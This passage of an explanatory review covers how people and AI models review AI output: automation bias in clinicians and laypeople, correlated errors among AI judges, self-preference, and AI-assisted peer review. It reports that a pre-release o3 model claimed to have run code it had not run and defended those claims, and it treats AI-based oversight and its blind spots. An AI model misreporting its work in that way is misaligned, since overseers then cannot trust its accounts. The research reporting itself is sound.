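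For each question, participants first stated how likely they thought each answer was. Then they read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, having been told that it was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 36 of the 48 questions (75%). They gave their probabilities again, spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI, and gave their final probabilities. Half of them also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer.

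Participants with the list got 73% of the questions right, and those without it got 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Each participant did about 16 hours of research, but neither group was more accurate than someone who accepted every AI answer without reading it, who would have got 75%.

On average, the research also made participants more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. It still had some value, because it raised their confidence less when the AI was wrong than when it was right.

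A participant who finds nothing wrong with an answer can reasonably become more confident in it, even if it is wrong. Suppose that 20 minutes of research would expose one in five of the AI's errors and would never cast doubt on a correct answer. A participant who starts out 75% confident and finds nothing wrong should go up to 79%. But confidence should drop to zero for the one in five wrong answers that the research exposes, so average confidence in wrong answers should fall to about 63%. Because it rose instead, participants were probably giving too much weight to a search that found no contradiction, or treating ambiguous findings as support.

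Recchia and colleagues interpret the increase as confirmation bias. Participants' notes fit this fairly well, but people also seem to have overestimated their own research. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI had to be correct. That follows only if the person would have found such information had it existed, which is a lot to expect of a layperson researching surgery for 20 minutes. Another participant reported making no progress on a legal question and accepted the AI's answer because it is right more often than not. This participant clearly deferred to the AI, which wasn't foolish given that it was right 75% of the time.

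The AI's suggestions for checking its own answers were of little use. For the 12 questions the AI got wrong, experts judged only 39% of its suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. In the first wave of 67 participants, those who received suggestions did slightly worse than those who didn't. In the second wave, Recchia and colleagues improved the instructions and offered $15 for each correct answer, and the two groups did equally well.

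Human reviewers did worse in an earlier experiment by the same team. In it, 192 people each answered four questions with the help of GPT-3.5, a weaker model that had answered exactly three of the four correctly when asked directly. People who simply chatted with it got 69% right, significantly less than the model's 75%. They deferred to it enough to repeat many of its errors, and when they overruled it they were too often wrong. But in 72 cases, a participant reached the right answer although the model had originally been wrong. In 40 of these, the participant had got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways, or both.

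These results seem to conflict with an influential study by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people who talked to a language model did better on difficult questions than either the people or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues thought that cross-examining the model had helped. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed 399 attempts at factual questions from that study and found that people who answered correctly had sent the model fewer messages (4.5 on average, against 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly). Accuracy was highest when people sent no messages.

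That would make sense if people answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30 out of 100 questions, and the model gets 60% right regardless of what the person knows. By copying the model on the other 70 questions, the person gets 72 right, 12 more than the model alone, despite accepting all 28 of its errors on those questions. The advantage shrinks as the model improves. At 95% accuracy, the same strategy adds only 1.5 correct answers, and it adds nothing once the model correctly answers every question the person knows.

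The reanalysis can't prove that people used this strategy, because harder questions probably led to both longer conversations and more wrong answers, which would produce the same pattern. On a second set of questions, about stories too long to read in the time allowed, the number of messages had no detectable relationship with accuracy. Recchia and colleagues think this fits their explanation, because nobody could know those answers in advance.

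They tested two simple aids on two-choice questions, with laypeople as judges, and they say the failure of these aids reveals little about the prospects of scalable oversight in general. Confirmation bias may be weaker when experts judge or when answers are easier to evaluate.

### Faulty advice to doctors

Qazi and colleagues (2025) studied people with more relevant expertise in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan into two groups and gave each doctor six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The doctors could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. One group had the original recommendations, and the other had versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

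Doctors with the original advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with the faulty advice. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points for diagnostic reasoning and 18 points for the doctors' first-choice diagnosis. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, with similar proportions in both groups, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

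These averages cover all six cases. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with untouched advice, the loss on the other three was about twice the average difference. The comparison group had good advice on every case, so some of the difference may come from losing that help. Only a third group without AI could show how much worse doctors did with faulty advice than they would have done alone. All the doctors in the trial had taken the course, so the trial shows that the course didn't prevent the problem but not whether it reduced it.

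A 2023 experiment found much larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The rate fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones. No real AI produced the suggestions, so these figures describe how radiologists responded to what they believed was AI advice, and the review warns against applying them directly to practice.

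Explanations don't reliably prevent deference either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy even when the AI gave visual explanations.

### Giving the AI too little weight

Other experiments find that experts rely too little on AI. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave professional radiologists AI predictions and found that their average performance did not improve, partly because they gave the predictions too little weight. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent evidence, although the same shadow on a scan may well mislead both.

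People in a fact-checking experiment also underused AI predictions. The researchers told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that this was mostly because people overestimated how good their own information was, and less because they undervalued the AI. This kind of overconfidence would be hard to detect with a survey about trust in AI.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases, either with conventional resources alone or with a language model as well. Doctors with the model scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model working alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who didn't have it, so the doctors who did have it could have gained much more from it. They may have rejected its advice or asked it the wrong questions, so distrust may not explain the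 whole gap.

The same group of people can both overuse and underuse AI output. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), doctors assessing one reasoning model trusted 67 of its incorrect outputs and distrusted 37 of its correct ones. If these doctors were more suspicious in general, they would trust fewer incorrect outputs but probably distrust more correct ones.

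In everyday practice, reviewers don't seem to defer to AI wholesale either. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the records of 75 health professionals in New York, who used only 19.4% of the replies AI had drafted for them. They may have had good reason to discard the rest, and the figure doesn't measure how carefully they checked the drafts they used. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, a statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment from those of doctors who didn't. This is good evidence against large-scale copying, but a doctor could still accept one wrong suggestion, and a comparison of writing patterns would be unlikely to detect it.

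### Why the results differ

Expertise seems to help when it lets reviewers reach their own answer. The very experienced radiologists in the mammography study resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, although they still followed them more than half the time. But professional training doesn't always help. Digital Health Insights reports two experiments in which an AI wrongly sorted fictitious patients by how well they would respond to a treatment. Doctors who saw the patients' actual outcomes continued to believe the classification, much as laypeople had in an earlier study. Few doctors have practice in recognizing from a series of outcomes that a classification is meaningless, so their medical knowledge may not have helped much.

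Less experienced reviewers also have more to gain from good advice. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* found that AI support may especially benefit inexperienced clinicians. Across all participants, accuracy was 62.5% when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested the wrong one. Part of that difference may be due to case difficulty, if the AI tended to fail on cases that people also find hard.

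The effort of checking also matters, both the effort of finding an error and that of reporting it, such as the typing that Beck and colleagues required. The teachers in Greece could do both with almost no effort and still left much of the error in place, so making checking easy does not guarantee that reviewers will correct the output. Recchia's participants, by contrast, would have needed some legal or surgical training to find many of the errors at all.

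Review works much better when the reviewer has something definite to compare the output with. *For the record* cites evidence that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor who dictated a note may remember what it should contain and can check a recording if unsure, whereas a doctor reviewing an AI's reply to a patient first has to work out what the right reply would be.

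Reviewers can defer more to AI output when the AI also helps them check it. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways of helping people verify AI answers about a document. Participants had the document alone, the document with relevant passages from it, or an AI-written explanation. Passages and explanations both made people more efficient, but explanations also made them rely more on the AI's answers and become worse at detecting the incorrect ones. An explanation saves time partly by giving the reviewer another reason to agree, whereas a passage at least lets them judge the source for themselves.

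There is less evidence on how the direction of errors matters, because of the studies covered here, only the one by Goulas and colleagues varied it at random. If their result applies to other work, an analyst would be more likely to accept an overly pessimistic forecast from an AI than from a colleague, but would treat an overly optimistic one the same way from either. It might not apply, because people often associate strict marking in schools with high standards.

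The harm from deference depends on how often the AI is wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI help. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of these (2.3%), while in 477 cases a pathologist who had been wrong without the AI was right with it. Even if the pathologists had followed the AI in all 120 errors, they would have gained far more correct diagnoses than they lost.

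Most of the experiments on deference used much less accurate AI. The share of wrong outputs was 22% in the study of patient messages, 25% in Recchia's, 30% in the later part of the mammography study, 50% for the doctors with faulty advice in Pakistan and 57% in the emissions tables that counted. Researchers need many errors to measure a catch rate with a few dozen people, but such high error rates make it hard to predict what happens when errors are rare. Each act of deference would be less likely to do harm, although reviewers would see fewer mistakes and might gradually check less.

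## Can one AI model independently review another's work?

An AI model can review another model's work with some independence, but choosing a model from a different company doesn't guarantee it, because models from different developers make many of the same mistakes. It is easier to control what the reviewing model knows about the other model's answer. Models sometimes rate their own output too highly, though less than early studies suggested.

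Suppose the consultancy replaces its analyst with a second AI model. The model can read all eighty pages in a minute, so lack of time is no longer a reason to defer. But both models may have been trained on the same trade press, so the second may accept the 12% figure for the same reasons the first produced it.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Researchers usually study this with multiple-choice tests, where they know the right answer and can see which wrong answer each model chose. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. Counting agreement on all questions would be misleading, because two models that are each right 90% of the time agree on most questions even if their errors are unrelated.

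One study compared 71 models on HELM, a set of tests run by Stanford University. When two models both got a question wrong, the average pair chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices among them would match a third of the time. For 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the rate of matching wrong answers was 42%. The rate expected by chance was 13% because most of those questions had ten options.

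Some of this overlap may come from the tests. One wrong option is often more plausible than the others, and if the answer key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer is marked wrong for the same choice. But the overlap also varied with the models. On HELM, two models' agreement was about 2 percentage points higher if they came from the same company, and more than 5 points higher when either model's accuracy was one standard deviation higher. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

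Suppose a reviewing model answers each question itself and passes the author model's answer if the two match. Suppose it also misses half of the questions that the author model misses. If the two give the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions they both miss, 30% of the author model's errors pass. If their wrong answers matched only at the chance rate of one third, 17% would pass. Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used one model's answers to mark other models. The marks overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than the marking model, because it accepted the errors it shared with them, and understated the accuracy of better models, because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever its own answer was wrong.

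Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity on a single scale:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would give the same answer. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. By chance, both would be right on 64% of questions and would share a wrong answer on another 1.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is (80 − 65.3) / (100 − 65.3), or 0.42. A similarity of 0 would mean they agree no more often than unrelated models, and 1 would mean they always agree. The full measure, called CAPA, uses the probability each model gives to every option, so a model split 51 to 49 between two options counts as close to one split 49 to 51.

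Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers accounted for the marked models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family and 67% of those from a Llama model, although the small model had scored lower on the multiple-choice version of the questions (41%, compared with 51% for the Llama model).

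Among 130 models, the more capable ones made mistakes that were more alike, even when the researchers compared only models from different developers. The evidence is correlational, since nobody has yet made a model less similar to others while keeping its ability the same. But if the trend holds, AI reviewers will share more of the mistakes of the models they review, at the same time as people become less able to spot those mistakes.

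### How many opinions are nine models worth?

The models in those two studies are old by now, but a similar problem appears when researchers combine several newer ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli estimated how many independent voters would carry the same information:

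effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

Here k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, the result is 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation would not raise it above about 2.6.

All nine models were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, so a reader who treated unanimity as near-certainty would be overconfident. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority of 100 people, but people disagree about many of these items, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. Human annotators still did much better on Kohli's measure, with 5.8 effective votes on the same items.

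*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a smaller loss in a different task, in which models chose the better of two responses. The ten models together were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

A majority vote doesn't recover the accuracy lost when models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Kohli likewise found that the best model matched or beat the panel. But relying on the best model requires knowing which one is best for the task, and Kohli notes that panels have beaten the average single model in earlier work.

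A majority vote among AI reviewers can be more likely to accept an error than a single reviewer is. Suppose an error is so plausible that each model has a 60% chance of accepting it. Even if the models decide separately, a majority vote of three models accepts it 65% of the time, and a vote of nine accepts it 73% of the time. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that asking more AI judges can make the acceptance of a wrong answer more likely when the judges share blind spots.

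A panel is more useful for raising doubts. On the Colombian questions, at least one of the 15 models was right 98.4% of the time. If any disagreement sent a question to a lawyer, an error shared by all the models could be missed on at most 1.6% of questions. The lawyer would also have to review many correct answers, because at least one of the 15 models is often wrong.

### What the reviewing model knows

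A language model bases its verdict on all the text it receives. If the second model continues the first one's conversation, that text includes the 12% figure, the argument for it and the client's enthusiastic emails. Starting a new conversation removes these, but it also removes clues that might help the reviewer, such as the name of the database the figure came from. It may be best to have the second model work out its own figure before it sees the first model's reasoning.

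Even one sentence about the drafter's record can undermine the review. In Lijo's experiment, described earlier, telling the reviewing model that 3% of drafts contained an error, instead of the true 30%, cut its lookups from nine per brief to about two. An instruction to treat that record as unverified made almost no difference.

When Lijo told the AI reviewer the true error rate, at levels from 2% upwards, it looked up either none or all nine of the figures in 96% of reviews. This is a poor way to use checks that take little effort, since a single lookup caught about a third of planted errors and three caught about half. This all-or-nothing pattern also means that a false statement about quality can stop nearly all checking, whereas it might make a human reviewer only somewhat less careful.

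When the reviewer had no information about the drafter's record, it checked every line of all 20 drafts it received. This suggests that leaving out the track record works better than warning the reviewer about it. Lijo cites two other 2026 studies with consistent results. In Kapetanovic and colleagues' study, AI judges' scores stayed close to earlier scores they had been told to disregard. In Alexopoulos and colleagues' study, AI code reviewers regained their ability to detect problems when the researchers removed misleading descriptions of the code rather than warning the reviewers about them.

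Withholding true information from a reviewer can waste the reviewer's time. A reviewer who knows that drafts are almost always right can check fewer of them. The 20 drafts that Lijo's reviewer checked in full contained no errors.

### Do models favour their own work?

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from elsewhere. It is the closest thing researchers have studied to a financial interest, which models don't have. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models favoured their own news summaries, and that this preference was associated with an ability to recognise their own text. Many developers responded by using a different model as the judge.

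Early tests of self-preference could mistake good judgment for bias, because a strong model that rates its answers above a weak model's may be right. Later studies therefore concentrated on cases where the model's own answer was the worse of the two. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that even these cases don't isolate self-preference, because a model that got a question wrong may find the question hard and so choose badly between any two answers to it.

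Roytburg and colleagues replace the judge model's own bad answer with another model's bad answer to the same question, and check whether the judge is less likely to pick it. On a set of everyday requests, for example, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own worse answers a 39% chance of winning, only about 7 percentage points more than it gave other models' worse answers. When they reran four earlier studies this way, including the one by Panickssery and colleagues, about half of the results lost statistical significance.

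The other half survived, and some of those effects were not small. Among the Qwen2.5 models tested on those everyday requests, the three smallest showed no excess preference for their own worse answers, but the excess was 5 points for the 7-billion-parameter model, 9 for the 14-billion and 12 for the 32-billion. A panel of three other AI models judged which answers were worse, so any errors the Qwen models share with that panel could affect these figures.

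Results for newer models are similar. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested ten of them. In the raw scores, GPT-5.5 rated its own output 0.86 points higher than that of others, while Grok 4.3 rated its own 0.67 points lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences. However, a label stating who had written the text could raise or lower the scores, so removing the author's name is an easy precaution.

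Hiding which model wrote an output may not stop a judge model from favouring models of its own family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work by Pombal and colleagues that found this preference even when judges had to follow a marking scheme. A shared style or shared mistakes could produce it without the judge identifying which model wrote the output.

### Do AI reviewers overrate AI-written papers?

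Scientific peer review is a good place to study these biases outside benchmarks. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, publishes its reviews and scores, including those for rejected papers. Two studies using ICLR papers have seemingly conflicting results on whether AI reviewers favour AI authors.

*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated a conference using 100 papers by human authors and papers that DeepSeek models wrote from the same keywords. DeepSeek-R1, which had supplied the ideas for the AI papers, also played the reviewers, the replying authors and the area chair (the senior academic who recommends a decision). It accepted 78% of the AI papers and 49% of the human ones. The pattern was the same when models from other developers did the reviewing, so it wasn't just a case of one model favouring its own ideas. The AI papers scored 6.2 on average and the human papers 5.9.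 The threshold for acceptance was 6, so this small difference changed many decisions.

The AI papers probably didn't deserve the AI reviewer's higher scores, because the system that wrote them had predicted its experimental results instead of running the experiments. Li and colleagues also asked people to compare 15 pairs of papers, each pair on the same topic. People chose the human paper in 57% of comparisons and the AI paper in 33%. These were the pairs in which the AI reviewer's scores had most favoured the AI paper, so the result shows that the reviewer made serious mistakes but not how often it made them.

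In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) studied more than 125,000 real paper-review pairs from ICLR and two other conferences. They used word frequencies to estimate which papers and reviews contained substantial AI text. At first, the ICLR data seemed to support Li and colleagues. Compared with other reviews, those written with AI help scored ordinary papers 0.25 points higher and papers written with AI help 0.63 points higher.

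But those averages compare different papers. Sharma and colleagues next compared the two scores given to each of 10,945 papers that had received both kinds of review. The extra generosity towards AI-assisted papers fell from 0.38 points to 0.10, which was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.058). They attribute the rest to paper quality. AI-assisted reviews were lenient towards weak papers of every kind, and AI-assisted papers were more common among the weak ones. AI-assisted papers made up 6.2% of the papers that another human reviewer had rated 3 or lower, and 2.2% of those rated 8 or higher.

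| | Li and colleagues | Sharma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| "AI" papers | Written entirely by AI, with predicted results | Written by people with some AI help |
| "AI" reviews | Written entirely by AI | Written by people with some AI help |
| What they compared | Different papers on the same topics | Two kinds of review of the same paper |
| Apparent favour to AI papers | 78% accepted, against 49% of human papers | 0.10 points, possibly due to chance |

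The studies therefore tested different things, and their findings could both be correct. A person who uses AI to write up a review can still decide the score. Sharma and colleagues' result also does not rule out a small bias. A separate analysis found about half a point of extra generosity towards AI-assisted papers of middling quality, although the within-paper comparison did not confirm it.

General leniency can't fully explain the simulation's results, though. It would narrow the gap between good and bad papers, but wouldn't by itself rank the worse paper higher. Style is a better explanation. When Li and colleagues had an AI model reword 40% of the human papers' text while keeping the content, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) found in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* that an AI rewrite based on an earlier AI review raised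 AI scores by 0.45 points. An AI reviewer may therefore overrate polished prose whoever wrote it, and AI authors write a lot of it.

### Human reviewers who use AI

Many peer reviewers now combine human and AI judgement. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 53% of reviewers said they used AI. Baumann and colleagues report that a detection tool classified 21% of the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 as entirely AI-generated.

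AI models reviewing on their own score papers generously. Fichtl and colleagues had GPT-5 review 50 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, and it gave an average score of 6.8, while human reviewers gave 4.3. Its ranking of the papers partly matched the human ranking (a correlation of 0.62), but two open models, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3, gave nearly every paper about 8 and showed no significant correlation with the human scores. In *Gen-Review*, Demetrio, Apruzzese and colleagues (2025) generated about 81,000 reviews with a GPT-4o-based tool and found that its ratings matched the conference's decisions only for accepted papers. One would expect this from a reviewer that recommends accepting most papers, and readers learn very little from such a reviewer's approval.

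Most of this generosity seems to disappear when a person is in charge of the review. In Sharma and colleagues' data, AI-assisted reviewers gave ordinary papers about 0.24 points more than unassisted reviewers of the same papers. GPT-4o reviewing alone gave ordinary ICLR papers 1.6 points more than people did, and almost all its scores were between 6 and 7. The assisted reviewers may have corrected the AI's scores, or they may have chosen the scores themselves and used AI only for the wording.

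Acceptance decisions show a similar difference. Up to 49% of the area chairs' reports at ICLR 2025 contained substantial AI text. At the same reviewer scores, papers with such a report had about 24% higher odds of acceptance, enough to turn an even chance into 55%. When Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o decide alone based on the reviews, it accepted 19% of a sample of papers, while the real area chairs had accepted 47%. So the area chairs were evidently not copying the model's decisions. Those who use AI may be more lenient to begin with, and the study doesn't show whether AI changed anyone's mind.

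The clearer loss is in variety of opinion. Baumann and colleagues compared reviews using numerical representations of their meaning. On a scale where 1 means identical, human reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.81 and AI reviews 0.88. The AI reviewers also reused phrases across papers. One stock question about how the method handles some difficulty appeared in Claude's reviews of 22% of papers, while the most common human phrases appeared in fewer than 1%.

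The difference was much smaller among the reviews that people submitted to ICLR 2026. Reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.486 when entirely AI-generated and 0.467 otherwise. Reviewers use different models and prompts, which may preserve some variety, and the detection tool may also have misclassified some reviews.

AI reviewers' scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.49) than with human scores (0.15). An area chair with four favourable reviews, two of them from AI, therefore has fewer than four independent opinions. Human scores also predicted the final decisions better. For an accepted and a rejected paper picked at random, the average human score ranks them correctly 82% of the time and the average AI score 71%. Part of that advantage probably comes from averaging more reviews, since most papers had several human reviews and only one or two from AI.

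Low correlation between AI and human reviews can also be useful, if the AI notices real problems that people miss. The 2026 AAAI conference gave every main-track paper an AI review alongside the human ones. In a survey that Baumann and colleagues describe, participants preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors. But they also thought the AI reviews made more technical errors and focused more on minor issues.

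In another arrangement, people form their own opinion before seeing the AI's. At ICLR 2025, reviewers submitted their reviews before receiving AI suggestions for making them clearer. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, report that reviewers revised about a quarter of the more than 20,000 reviews in the trial. The reviewers they surveyed and interviewed welcomed help with clarity but resisted suggestions that challenged their judgement of the paper. This resistance probably limits both the harm the AI can do and the number of mistaken judgements it can correct.

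### Can a model check its own work?

Having a model check its own answer is the easiest kind of review, but the least independent. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this kind of review with questions about medical images. Six models each judged wrong answers from all six, in a fresh conversation and without being told which model had written them. After the researchers adjusted for some models being more lenient and some errors being harder to spot, every model was still more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was its own, with odds between 2.3 and 8.5 times higher.

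For a model that catches 70% of other models' errors, this would mean catching only 21% to 50% of its own. The models didn't know which answers were theirs, so this need not be favouritism. A model that misreads a scan the first time is likely to misread it again. Ghanem's coincident-failure ratio is meant to expose this problem, and *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) likewise calls for testing a reviewer on errors made by the model whose work it reviews.

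*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that models trained to check their own solutions became much more accurate at it, and also better at checking another model's solutions. But higher average accuracy doesn't show that the errors a model still misses are independent of the errors it makes when writing solutions.

A reader usually sees only the model's statement that it has checked the work. The AI that drafted the warehouse report can add "all figures verified against source data" without opening the data. In April 2025 the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model often claimed to have taken actions it had not taken, such as running code, and defended the claims when questioned.

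Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules for their models forbid false claims to have checked a figure. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks Claude to be honest about what it did and didn't do and how confident it is in its conclusions. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, says that by default a model should not mislead users through false statements or deliberate omissions. But the manager can't tell from these rules whether a particular claim is true.

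A record made outside the model can show whether the reviewer looked up the figures. Lijo counted lookups on the server that supplied them, without relying on the reviewer's account of its work. In 26 of the 40 reviews with the instruction about track records, the model described the 3% error rate as unverified, and the server recorded no lookups.

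## Do readers trust AI output more when told that a person reviewed it?

Usually they don't, at least when the statement also reveals that an AI was involved. In several experiments, people rated work by an AI and a person together about as low as work by an AI alone. In others, AI labels made little difference, so a reviewer had little lost trust to restore. But almost no experiments have varied only the review statement, so its effect is still uncertain.

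Most of these experiments keep the output the same and change only the label, so they measure only how readers respond to being told that a person reviewed the output.

### Good news and bad news in one sentence

Suppose the consultancy changes its cover from "reviewed by a senior analyst" to "drafted by AI and reviewed by a senior analyst". A manager who had assumed a person wrote the report now learns that an AI drafted it, which may lower trust, and that someone checked the draft, which may raise it. If the manager trusts the report less, the review could still have helped, because trust might have fallen further without it.

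To measure how a review statement affects trust, researchers need to compare two groups that both know AI produced the output, only one of which is told that a person reviewed it. A third group that believes a person wrote the output, or sees no label, lets researchers measure how much knowing about the AI's involvement lowers trust.

Disclosures often say both that AI was used and that a person reviewed its output. *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (2026), a position paper on AI disclosures in news, says that its author used Claude Opus 4.6 to help structure and draft it, and reviewed and revised everything the AI generated. Readers have more reason to believe the admission of AI use than the claim of review. Few people would falsely admit to using AI, but anyone who has used it would like readers to think they checked the result.

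### A doctor who checks the chatbot

The largest experiments on this question concern medical advice. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed 2,280 people four short online exchanges about giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and reflux disease. ChatGPT had drafted the answers, and a physician had edited them and checked their accuracy. The researchers told one group that the answers came from a human physician, another that they came from an AI, and a third, correctly, that they came from both.

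In the first of two studies, with 1,050 participants, answers labelled "human" received higher reliability ratings than those labelled "AI" (by 0.28 standard deviations) or "human + AI" (by 0.29). These gaps are small. A person picked at random from the "human" group would have given a higher rating than one picked at random from the "AI" group about 58% of the time. The gaps in perceived empathy were almost the same size (0.27 and 0.26), and the labels had no detectable effect on how easy people found the answers to understand.

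Adding a doctor to the AI therefore did not measurably restore trust. But with 350 people in each group, the first study could have missed a benefit about half as large as the penalty.

The second study found the same pattern among 1,230 people who were representative of the UK population. Participants were also less willing to follow the advice under either AI label than under the "human" label, by at least 0.31 standard deviations. But when the researchers offered a link to the platform that had supposedly produced the answers, 22.9% of the "human + AI" group saved it, compared with 18.5% of the "AI" group and 19.3% of the "human" group. Neither AI group differed significantly from the "human" group. Saving the link was the only behavior the study measured, and it is a much smaller step than taking medical advice.

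The doctor's role in these studies was closer to editing the answers than to judging them. A question at the end of the second study described the combined source as a chatbot's answers, "revised and supplemented by a licensed medical doctor". The platform description added that a doctor reviewed every response, but participants read that description only after rating the advice. They never learned how long the doctor spent or how many mistakes the doctor caught.

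Given how little they knew, participants may have been right not to raise their ratings much. If the doctor missed as many errors as the Baltimore–Washington doctors described earlier, treating "AI" and "human + AI" advice almost alike would be reasonable. But that wouldn't justify preferring the "human" answers, which had the same text.

A smaller experiment had a similar result. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) gave 100 people ten medical questions each, answered by either doctors or GPT-3. Each participant was told, at random, that all the answers came from a "Doctor", an "AI" or a "Doctor assisted by A.I." Participants trusted accurate AI answers more under the "Doctor" label than under the other two. The abstract of the version later published in NEJM AI, quoted in a blog post by Glessmer (2025), reports no significant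 improvement for the "assisted" label.

Only about 33 people saw each label, so the experiment would have missed a moderate benefit. The "assisted" label also describes a doctor writing with an AI's help, not a doctor reviewing what an AI wrote. It earned less trust than a doctor alone, which is a little surprising because one might expect that arrangement to be more reassuring.

Professionals may also rate work lower when they know it came from an AI. In a study by Shekar and colleagues, three physicians who could see the source of each answer rated the AI answers as less accurate and less complete than doctors' answers. Six other physicians, who didn't know the sources, rated the two kinds about equally. Because each group had different physicians, some of the difference may come from who did the rating rather than from knowing the source.

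Reis and colleagues cite contrary evidence about the human role from a 2021 online experiment by Aoki, in which an assurance that humans would keep the final decision raised trust in a combination of human and AI. A person who decides has more responsibility than one who reviews, and may seem less likely to approve the AI's answer without checking it. But Reis and colleagues also cite a study in which the public's reservations about medical AI persisted even when the AI was under medical supervision.

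### Trust in the person who used the AI

Disclosing AI use can also change what readers think of the person or firm that discloses it. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this. More than 5,000 people took part, according to a release from the researchers' university, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

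Schilke and Reimann tried gentler disclosures, including one saying that AI had only done the proofreading and one saying that a human had reviewed the AI's output. Trust still fell in every case, so people trusted a user who disclosed AI use and mentioned a review less than one who disclosed nothing. Ober gives no separate figure for the human-review version, so mentioning the review may have reduced the loss of trust without eliminating it.

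The penalty was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate, but it didn't disappear. It also occurred whether or not people already knew about the AI, which suggests that disclosure doesn't lower trust only by giving readers bad news. Even a manager who already knew how the consultancy worked might react to seeing it in print.

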